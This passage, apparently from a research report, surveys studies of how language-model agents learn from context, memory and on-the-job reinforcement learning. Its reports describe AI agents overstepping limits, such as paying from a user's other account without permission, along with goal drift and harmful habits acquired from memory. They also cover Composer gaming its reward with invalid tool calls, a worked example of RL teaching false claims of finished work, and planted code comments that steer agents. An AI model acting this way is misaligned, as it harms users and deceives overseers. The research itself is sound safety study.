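Here b is the model's starting point after training, and N is the number of examples in the context that fit the concept. The factor γ sets how strongly examples count, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The term am is the effect of steering. A log odds of 0 means even chances, −3 means odds of about 1 to 20, and 3 means about 20 to 1.

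If b is −6, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering, the concept has a probability of about 0.25 per cent with no examples. The probability rises to 5 per cent with nine examples, 50 per cent with 36 and 95 per cent with 81. So the first few examples seem to have almost no effect, and then the behaviour changes within a few dozen. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds would reduce the number of examples needed to reach 50 per cent from 36 to 16.

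To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues filled a model's context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular character would, then asked the model whether a new statement was something it would say. Three of the characters were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and two were kinds of moral nihilist. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual answers, and its predictions of the halfway point had a correlation of 0.97. The pattern also appeared when the team scrambled the labels in a task about the sentiment of financial news, so it is not limited to characters.

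In this model, developers control b. Training that suppresses a character lowers its starting odds, so the context must contain more examples to bring it out. If b were −8, the halfway point would move from 36 examples to 64. The formula implies that enough consistent examples will always bring the character out, although that goes beyond what the team tested. It also has no term for whether a concept is good or bad, so examples of cruelty count toward a cruel character in the same way that examples of kindness count toward a kind one.

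The evidence comes from small models and from choices between a concept and its opposite. The formula fits average behaviour better than individual answers. The next section covers the separate question of how far real agents drift over long contexts.

### Signals that look like reward prediction errors

Neither account includes a reward, but a prompt can include one, such as a statement that the model has just won five points. A model that gets better at winning points must somehow keep track of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3 70B, a larger Meta model, for a reward prediction error like the one dopamine neurons seem to carry.

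In each round of the main task, the model chose left or right twice. The first choice led to one of two places and earned nothing, while the second earned points. To do well, the model had to base its first choice on the points it could earn afterward. The researchers told it to collect as many points as it could and ran 100 experiments of 30 rounds, making the first seven rounds random. The model often found the best route, but a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

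Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from prediction errors, fit the larger model's choices better than a variant that used only immediate points. A model based only on repetition fit them worse than chance.

A single unit in a language model often helps represent many unrelated things. To separate them, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few active features. One feature in block 34 of the model's 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error. For example, it jumped when the researchers changed the points without warning. When they switched this feature off, the model earned fewer points and behaved less like a Q-learner. Switching off a feature unrelated to the error did not make the model's choices less like a Q-learner's.

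In another task, the model read the moves and rewards of simulated agents learning to cross a small grid and predicted their next moves. Its predictions got worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones and left the moves unchanged. So it was using the rewards and had not simply memorised the moves.

The last task had no rewards. The model read a list of words produced by a random walk around a hidden network and had to predict the next word. The team again found a feature that tracked a prediction error, but the error was about which places in the network would come up later. Switching off this feature cut the model's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent.

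That last result changes how we should interpret the others. Prediction errors are useful for learning about any sequence, so computing them would help a network trained to predict text. In an animal, innate circuitry supplies the reward used to calculate the error. Llama seems to compute a similar error, but the prompt supplied both the reward and the instruction to pursue points. The comparison with the brain therefore applies to the dopamine neurons but not to the circuits for taste, pain and social contact that send them reward signals.

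The team trained separate autoencoders for each task and studied only one large model, so we don't know whether the model uses one general-purpose error signal for all tasks. They also couldn't say which circuit produces the features.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) compare some units in language models to the brain's reward system. They report "value neurons", which predict whether a model will reach the right answer, and "dopamine neurons", which track how much each paragraph of its reasoning raises or lowers that chance. In both cases, less than 1 per cent of the units in a layer carried most of the information. When they silenced the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, its score on a mathematics test fell from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent, but its recall of facts hardly changed. Silencing random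 units made almost no difference to the mathematics score.

Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity and would matter for other reasons. "Reward" here means an answer the researchers marked correct, so the value neurons resemble a student's sense of how an exam is going. They estimate value, which doesn't establish that the model finds correct answers rewarding. Dopamine helps to change connections between an animal's neurons, whereas the model's signals last only as long as the calculation unless an outside program acts on them. Xu and colleagues wrote such a program, which used the dopamine neurons to choose among four possible next paragraphs. Across three models, average accuracy on the mathematics test was 72.3 per cent, against 66.1 per cent when the program chose at random.

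### How much does a stated reward teach?

A model can represent a reward without learning much from it. To test this, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, had a model attempt the same task repeatedly with earlier attempts and their scores in its context, and tampered with the scores. The tasks included writing short programs, scored by the share of tests passed, and working through elementary science experiments in a text-based simulation.

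Models improved when they could see their earlier attempts. When researchers reversed the scores on those attempts, so that the worst had the highest scores, performance stayed well above that of a model with no memory and only slightly below that of one with true scores. A learner driven by reward should have got worse. Using random scores, or none at all, also made little difference. In a stricter test with fixed memories, the researchers examined 360 combinations of model and programming task. Memory helped in 147 of them, and true scores worked better than both random and reversed ones in only 14.

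The models mostly imitated earlier attempts. Having an attempt in its context, even a bad one, made a model more likely to repeat it. Without memory, the model repeated its lowest-scoring attempt 0.7 per cent of the time. With that attempt in its context and no scores, the rate rose to 3.1 per cent, and adding the true low score reduced it only to 2.5 per cent. Marking every attempt as a failure, or telling the model to try something different, barely reduced copying. Moving the best attempt to the end of the memory raised its repeat rate from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent, a much larger effect than any change to the scores.

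A model that read a record of its own mistake became slightly more likely to repeat it, even with the bad mark attached. Pain has the opposite effect, making a mistake less likely to recur. Storing something other than the raw attempt may help. When written reflections on what had gone wrong replaced the attempts, the copying disappeared.

These results seem to conflict with those of Demircan and colleagues, whose model did use stated rewards. Size may explain part of the difference, since the small Llama also failed at the points task. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and three of the smaller commercial models, including GPT-5-mini. None had more than 100 billion parameters. The tasks also differ. In the two-choice game, only the points distinguish left from right, whereas a model has already learned a good deal about what a working program looks like.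 Stated rewards may matter most where training has left a model with no strong preference. If so, they would be weakest where a model has a strong habit that developers or users want to override.

### Training a network to learn from reward

Kwon and colleagues studied ordinary language models, but developers can also train a network specifically to learn from rewards in its context. This is called meta-reinforcement learning. For example, a network might play thousands of pairs of slot machines, with different odds each time. It receives its past choices and winnings as input, and training changes its weights to increase its total winnings. To do well across all the pairs, it has to try both machines and then stay with the better one. Once its weights are frozen, it can do the same with a new pair.

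This is closer to what evolution did than anything an ordinary chatbot does, because past rewards shaped a learner that now pursues rewards without further supervision. But the frozen network still receives its winnings as an input, so if someone fed it losses through that input instead, it would presumably pursue losses in the same way.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two related methods. In algorithm distillation, the method in Byrnes's Breakout example, a transformer learns from the full record of how another program, the teacher, improved through rewards. The transformer copies how the teacher responded to those rewards. The decision-pretrained transformer does not need a teacher that improves. Developers label the best action in each training task, and the network learns to use a record of past play, which can be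 random, to choose that action.

In theory, an ideal decision-pretrained transformer would weigh evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Chen and colleagues tested this with simple gambling tasks. If a machine's payouts don't change over time, the order in which they appeared should not affect the next choice. But reordering the record changed the networks' choices, even when their overall results closely matched those of a proper statistical method. Versions that also predicted rewards failed a further test of whether their choices stayed the same on average after they had imagined more evidence. So a developer can choose the training reward, see good results and still not know exactly what learning rule the network has acquired. The finding is also a reason to treat "belief" in the previous account as a useful description of behaviour and not as a literal mechanism.

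Developers now apply the same idea to language-model agents. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains an agent to write notes that it will need when its context fills up and a new one begins. Training rewards or penalizes every token the agent wrote during a task based on the final result, including notes from much earlier. The reward depends on correct answers, valid notes, proper format and well-judged confidence. In early experiments, agents often learned to fool the language model that graded their answers, so the team added checks for vague or overlong answers. The note-taking habits remain in the weights after training, including any bad ones that the checks missed.

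Once such a system is in use, someone still has to supply any new rewards, usually before anyone knows the right answer. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. Its method retrieves similar questions, also without answers, and derives a label to use in place of the correct answer. It then writes reward messages and feedback into the context based on that label. If the label is wrong, the message will reward a mistake, and the method has no independent check like the one the gut provides on sweetness.

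### How these signals compare with innate reward

The learned signals clearly have only one of the five properties in the yardstick, which is that they respond to experience as it arrives. Llama's error feature changed as soon as the points did.

The signals that steer a model as it learns from its context are only partly specified in advance. The weights that compute prediction errors exist before a new task begins, but in Llama nobody designed them, and they don't determine what counts as a reward. Meta-reinforcement learning comes closer to specifying the signals in advance, because developers choose the reward that shapes the learner. But the learner's response to that reward is learned, and tests like those of Chen and colleagues show that it can differ from the one developers intended.

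The signals cause no lasting change unless the agent or its software saves some text. Unlike pain, they do not operate throughout a lifetime, because each conversation starts from the same weights.

A model can't change its weights by thinking, so it can't rewrite its learning rule that way. But its reward is only text, so a customer, a web page or one of the agent's own notes can supply a new one.

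Control is therefore divided between developers, who determine the learning rule and the starting odds of each concept, and whoever writes the context, who provides the examples, the targets and any stated reward. Suppose a dishonest supplier sends the invoice agent a file of 40 past cases in which someone approved the supplier's bills without checking them. An accountant notices and marks every case "0 points, do not repeat". If the results of Kwon and colleagues apply to this kind of work, the marks would offer little protection, and the accountant would do better to delete the file.

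## Do trained weights keep an agent's aims steady as its context and memory grow?

The supplier's file can mislead the invoice agent only while it is in the agent's context. But if the agent writes "approve this supplier's bills without checking" in its notes, it will read that instruction again next month, long after someone has deleted the file. The weights stay the same throughout, but the text they process changes, and the agent writes more and more of that text itself.

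### How agent memory works

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent into four parts that can change during use: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the way it organises the steps of a task. If only the memory changes, their general formula for learning from a task becomes:

new memory = f(old memory, record of the task, feedback)

The feedback may come from outside, such as a customer's rating, or from the model's own critique of its work. The function f stands for all the rules about what to write, keep and discard. In a typical agent, the loop has five steps.

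| Step | Example | Who usually sets the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The agent files a bill from a new supplier | The trained weights, responding to the context |
| Decide what to note | It writes "this supplier bills twice a month" | The model, within the developer's instructions; a user may also ask it to remember something |
| Store | The software saves the note and drops old ones when space runs out | The developer's code |
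| Retrieve | The software loads notes about this supplier before the next bill | The developer's code, or the model if it can search its own files |
| Act again | The agent files the next bill with the notes in its context | The trained weights, responding to a changed context |

Existing systems differ in what they keep from past tasks. SE-Agent, a coding agent, condenses its past attempts into general strategies. AgentNet saves records of both successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task.

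A rule about which cases an agent keeps in memory can work much like a reward. Suppose a customer service agent grants half of all doubtful refund requests, and the developer's code stores only the cases that customers rated five stars. Customers give five stars to 90 per cent of refunds and 30 per cent of refusals. Out of 100 requests, 45 refunds and 15 refusals enter the memory, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the agent then copies that mix, and each new batch replaces the last, the ratio triples with each batch, reaching 9 to 1 after the second and 27 to 1 after the third. The agent then grants nearly every doubtful request, although nobody changed its weights or told it to seek high ratings.

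This is a weak form of designed reward. The developer sets a rule before the agent starts work that favours some experiences over others, as the innate circuits for taste and pain do. But the rule can only select from things the agent already does, and it depends on the agent's tendency to imitate what it reads. Kwon and colleagues found that models copy earlier attempts almost regardless of the scores beside them, which suggests that the choice of what to store matters more than any score attached to it. When the model chooses what to write down, the developer has even less control and must rely on training and instructions.

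### How a loop can optimise without a reward

Behaviour can also move steadily in one direction when nobody filters the memory. Alexander Pan and colleagues described this effect in 2024, and Pan's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), sets out the theory and experiments in full. In each round, the agent's output changes something in the world, the result enters its context, and the agent works on the same goal again with more information.

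Pan calls the harmful version in-context reward hacking. Let R measure success at the stated goal and S measure a harm that the goal leaves out. The world starts in state w₀ and ends in state wₙ. In-context reward hacking has occurred if both have increased:

R(w₀) < R(wₙ) and S(w₀) < S(wₙ)

In the main experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories in the style of four American news organisations. Another model, GPT-3.5, compared each new tweet with the previous one and judged which was more engaging. The winner went back into GPT-4's context with a request for a more engaging tweet. Over 11 rounds, engagement scores rose, and so did toxicity as measured by Perspective, a widely used classifier. One series began with sad news of a deadly crowd crush in Seoul and ended with a tweet that blamed faulty leadership and warned readers that their city could be next. Average toxicity remained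 low, at roughly 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rise was statistically detectable only after several rounds.

A second set of experiments used no engagement scores. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 carried out 144 simulated tasks, and the researchers made the simulated software return errors, which indicated that something had failed but not what to do instead. The agents often found another way to finish the task, but their violations of the user's unstated limits tended to become more severe with each error. For example, a GPT-3.5 agent had to send someone $332 from an account that held too little money. It tried to top up the account and got another error. Then it listed the user's other linked accounts and paid from one of them without permission.

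Asking GPT-4 for a more engaging tweet "that is not toxic" reduced the rise in toxicity but did not stop it. When Pan repeated the experiment with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3, the larger models wrote more engaging and more toxic tweets. Toxicity also increased when four agents each saw the most engaging tweet that any of them had written in the last round, so hiding an agent's own old tweets from it would not be enough to prevent the problem.

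These experiments are better evidence about whether a model respects unstated limits than about whether its aims change. Every prompt asked for a more engaging tweet, so GPT-4 had the same goal in the last round as in the first. Its training against toxic language evidently did not stop the tweets from becoming nastier. Language models played most of the other parts, including the audience and the bank, and all the models tested are now old. Pan, who worked part-time at the AI company xAI while finishing the dissertation, says that similar feedback loops later caused misalignment in two commercial products, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's Codex.

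### What happens when the record favours a bad habit

Shao and colleagues studied a similar problem in agents with stored memories. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. In these histories, an action that harmed the user or the business had often brought success. They then gave the agent a new request for which that action would be wrong. None of the seven models tested acted unsafely without the history, but with it, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had worked before in more than 60 per cent of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

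The team designed these histories to tempt the models, so the percentages measure how easily a bad record can mislead an agent, not how often such records arise. A longer simulation suggests how such a record could arise. An agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer service and stored its experiences. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The result comes from one service scenario with ten test questions, so it shows that a single incident can abruptly change an agent's behaviour, but not how common that is.

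Memory can also weaken habits unrelated to its contents. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4 per cent of these requests without the saved strategies but only 54.4 per cent with them, and the share that produced working harmful results rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases with saved strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Because the comparison was with an agent that had no saved strategies at all, part of the effect may come from adding a long text of any kind.

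Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision helped somewhat. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose to 66.9 per cent, and the average unsafe rate in the 40 written cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Both rates were still worse than without memory.

Researchers had already found that retraining a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, in a paper cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), report that narrow examples in the context can have the same broad effect without retraining. If so, checking an agent's notes only for bad advice about the current task would miss some of the risk.

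### How well do agents keep a goal over time?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents managing a simulated investment fund one explicit goal and measured how closely they kept to it during a long task. The goal, set in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a model's context), was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. No stock served both goals. The agents then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct orders to change.

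The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent of its available money into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it had a drift score of 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore the other reduced drift substantially in every model.

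In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit as a temporary step, then return to their main goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still returned to its main goal after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens. Its drift score for new investments was zero in all 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell a few old holdings.

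To find out why agents drifted, the team replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the system prompt did not seem to be the main cause. The team then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift grew with the number of random replies. Arike and colleagues concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant, but it agrees with what Kwon and colleagues found about copying.

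In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models and a more explicit prompt. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all kept to the profit goal through 30 rounds of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, the older model included for comparison, drifted.

The newer models did less well when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 rounds, and received its whole history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that write out their reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a longer version, where GPT-4o mini had also pursued a temporary goal for 32 rounds,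 only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten rounds. Most of the others spent new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then edited the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude also did well.

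Drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths gave them reasons to put the sickest first. After taking over a queue from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than trading stocks with many tools. They ran each emergency-room experiment only five times and each investment experiment ten times.

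So frozen weights can keep an agent on a clearly stated goal for a long time, and newer models are better at this than older ones. An agent's steadiness still depends on whose behaviour fills its context. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, but developers still worry about drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as harder to detect and correct in real time than simple errors, because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. It proposes training a second agent to watch the first and intervene.

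### When instructions conflict with trained values

In the investment test, a goal from the prompt competed with any values the model had acquired in training. When the prompt simply asked for profit, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest, with scores above 0.9. People worried about pollution sent the messages pressing them to change. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to have. They could not tell whether the models preferred the environmental goal or the messages for it happened to be more persuasive. But part of the apparent drift may come from a stable trained value overriding the prompt.

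Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Their agents added 12 features to a small software project, one at a time, under a standing rule that favoured one value over another. In one project, the rule required the agent to pass on customer records with names and other personal details intact, under an authorised agreement. Comments in the code contained arguments for removing those details. Another version reversed the rule and the comments. The team ran each version ten times, with and without the comments, on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1.

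GPT-5 mini followed the rule to pass on full records when no comments opposed it, but broke it almost every time when some did. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy. Under the reversed rule, which protected privacy, both models hardly ever broke it in response to comments that favoured fuller data. In a payments project, GPT-5 mini was given a rule to skip a repeated security check to save time. It followed the rule in every run at first, but was breaking it in all of them by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed the same rule, though Grok broke it at every step in one run.

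GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 therefore seem to prioritize privacy, and in at least some settings security, over the instructions that conflicted with them. Comments did, however, lead Grok Code Fast 1 to break a rule that protected privacy, and it told the user that it was exporting records without removing personal details.

Some comments looked like new orders from people with authority. According to one, outside auditors had found a critical violation and a new privacy policy took effect immediately. A human engineer might reasonably have stopped work after reading that. But the agent cannot easily check who wrote the comment. Anyone who can edit the code could invent a security problem to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions, and the agent's good values would make the trick more effective.

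### Could reflection reorganise an agent's values?

If someone clears the context and memory after any of these experiments, the model behaves as it did before. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, describes three ways an agent's values might change more lastingly during use. In one, developers lose control over what the agent learns because it trains on whatever data its job supplies rather than data they selected. The other two, reflection and spread between agents through shared memory, can happen even if the weights stay frozen.

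The argument about reflection draws on value systematisation, an idea from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An agent systematises its values when it comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions about promises, fairness and kindness may decide that these things matter only because they increase welfare. The new principle settles cases that the old intuitions left open, and it may lead the person to care more about animals. An extreme version in which only eliminating suffering matters could also justify mass murder.

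Subramani and colleagues suggest several things that could start this process in an AI agent. Its goals may conflict, as when an honest answer would help someone do harm, and the agent may respond by ranking one goal above the other. It may face a situation where people have no clear preferences for it to follow. A change in its beliefs about the world may also affect its values. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for instance, concluded that personal identity is just psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people. Some developers encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it genuinely endorses them.

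Seth Herd, another writer on AI safety, had made a related argument in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*. Herd argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities, may examine its own goals without being asked if it is built on a language model, and find that they are misaligned. Frozen weights would then offer little protection, because the misalignment could be in them from the start.

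One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. Subramani and colleagues reply that planning already involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. They admit that it is less obvious whether the agent would also question its highest aims, and that several other researchers disagree with them. They give reasons to expect value systematisation in AI agents but no observed case of it.

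The part about memory has more support. Until recently, any conclusion a chatbot reached about its goals disappeared when the conversation ended, but an agent with memory can save it. Arike and colleagues asked investment agents to state their goal at the end of the hardest test, which combined a temporary goal with outside pressure. GPT-4o mini named something close to the competing goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. If an agent like GPT-4o mini saved its answer as a note, it could start its next session with the wrong goal, even though it had never reflected on anything.

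The agent still processes a saved conclusion with the same weights every time it reads it. According to Bigelow and colleagues' formula, if training makes a set of values unlikely, it takes more text to bring those values out. Subramani and colleagues likewise hope that thorough training in a good character would prevent reflection from dramatically overriding it. They think the danger is much greater with unbounded updates, which can take a system arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, than with bounded ones, such as a limited set of notes that people can read and delete.

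### How values could spread through shared memory

Values can also pass from one agent to another. Subramani and colleagues expect agents that learn on the job to share memories, because it is inefficient for each to learn everything alone. An early version of this exists in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where several agents working on a task can read the same instruction file.

When agents share memory, one agent's rare mistake can affect all of them. If 1,000 agents keep private notes, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance per day of writing a harmful lesson into them, then each agent's daily chance of picking up such a lesson is also 0.01 per cent. If they all use one shared file, each agent picks up a harmful lesson whenever any of them writes one. The daily chance of that is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Useful lessons spread the same way, which is the reason to share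 memory.

So far, observers have seen values or personas spread only indirectly, with people's help. The essay cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopted in long conversations. These characters encouraged users to bring them back in new chats, share the prompts that produced them and post descriptions of them online, where other people and AI systems could find them. Menon and colleagues found experimental evidence that one model's drift can pass directly to another. But they arranged the transfer, and they tested choices about stocks and patients, not an agent's efforts to influence its successors.

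The more worrying claims are conjecture. AI safety researcher Alex Mallen argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread because, unlike a preference for short sentences, it gives an agent a reason to pass it on. This resembles natural selection, but the desire can spread only if some agent acquires it and can write where others will read. Another writer, Egg Syntax, describes agents that copy the files defining their personality and start new agents with those files in context. That would be easier than stealing a model's weights, because the files are small and contain ordinary text.

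Subramani and colleagues worry that all three kinds of change could reinforce each other. An agent might pick up a bad habit while working, turn it into a general principle through reflection and then write that principle into a shared file. Each step is theoretically possible, and parts of the first and last have appeared in experiments, but nobody has observed the whole sequence.

### What frozen weights share with innate circuitry

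Frozen weights resemble innate reward circuitry in that they exist before the agent starts work and stay constant while it learns. The agent can't rewrite them by thinking or taking notes. They also give the agent preferences that nobody has to restate, such as GPT-5 mini's preference for security, and these can persist through a long series of arguments against them.

But the weights do not score outcomes as they happen. When mice ate the artificially sweetened gel, their hunger neurons responded less and less as the expected calories did not arrive, regardless of what the mice had learned about the taste. The refund agent had no comparable check. Its unnecessary refund cost the business money, but the only signal that reached its memory was a high rating.

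Developers can add a check by having the model judge its own results and storing the verdict as feedback. The weights then produce a kind of score, but only when the software requests it. If the model judges its work with the same history in its context, that history can distort the verdict too. GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal as its own after drifting, so it would probably have approved of its trades.

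## What does reinforcement learning on the job put back?

The refund agent with frozen weights had no signal that its generous refunds cost the business money. On-the-job reinforcement learning supplies one. A program scores what happens after an action, and the score changes the weights. The best-documented commercial example comes from Cursor, a company whose code editor includes two AI models of its own. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request.

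### How Cursor trains Composer on its users

Composer gets most of its training before release. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor gave a recent version further training on text and code, then large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real users' problems. But simulating a user's computer is much easier than simulating the user, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that earn more reward there.

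Training on real use avoids both problems. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a cycle with five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer, and software in the editor records how users respond.
2. Other programs turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of software tasks.
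5. If the tests show no significant loss of ability, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Most users react within an hour of seeing an edit.

Jackson and colleagues do not publish the full reward function, but they say it comes from users' responses and that part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. To measure the effect on Composer 1.5, they ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These are modest gains from Cursor's own test, and the company gives no starting rates, user numbers or margins of error.

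### From a keypress to a change in the weights

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. Tab gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

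0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25 per cent, so Tab does best by making no suggestion below that level. Cursor doesn't specify how the model should estimate p. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, once used a separate small model to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor's method builds that judgement into the weights of the model that writes the suggestions. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

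The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

To change the weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient. The policy is the model's rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s, θ), which means the probability of action a in situation s when the weights are θ. The average reward J changes with the weights as follows:

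∇J(θ) = average of [∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make an action more likely, and R is the reward the action earned. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The average must be taken over actions the current model chose, so data from an old version is less useful once the weights have changed. This is why Cursor releases new versions so often. For Tab, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

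The same formula can train an agent to mislead people, even if nobody intends it. Imagine an agent that has run out of time on a task. It can admit that the task is unfinished, which users accept 60 per cent of the time, or claim that it is finished, which they accept 70 per cent of the time because some of them don't check. Acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0. Let p now be the probability of the false claim, and let θ be a single adjustable number, the log odds of that claim. Then:

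J = 0.7p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.1p

slope of J = 0.1 × p(1 − p)

If the odds start even, the slope is 0.025. With a learning rate of 1, the first update moves θ from 0 to 0.025 and p from 50 to 50.6 per cent. If every update follows the expected slope exactly, the changes accumulate:

| Updates | Chance of the false claim | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65.0% |
| 10 | 56% | 65.6% |
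| 50 | 75% | 67.5% |
| 100 | 87% | 68.7% |

The learning rate is arbitrary, so the number of updates can't be used to predict anything about a real product. But the direction of change depends only on the ten-point difference in acceptance. A company that watched the acceptance rate would see it improve steadily as the agent became less honest. One of Cursor's measures, whether an edit stays in the code, would be harder to game this way because it depends on what users do later.

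Real updates are much noisier. Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches of data to make progress. The random error in the difference between the two acceptance rates would be about 7 percentage points with 100 responses of each kind, which could easily hide a gap of 10 points, but about 0.7 points with 10,000 of each. A product with many users can therefore learn from a weakness in their attention that no single user would notice.

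### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Cursor reports two cases in which Composer gained reward, or avoided losing it, without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

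Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick, but the policy gradient can explain it without any planning. On a hard task, most real attempts fail and get negative rewards, which make those attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the others become more likely. Broken calls never got a negative reward, so they gained probability as the real attempts lost it. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

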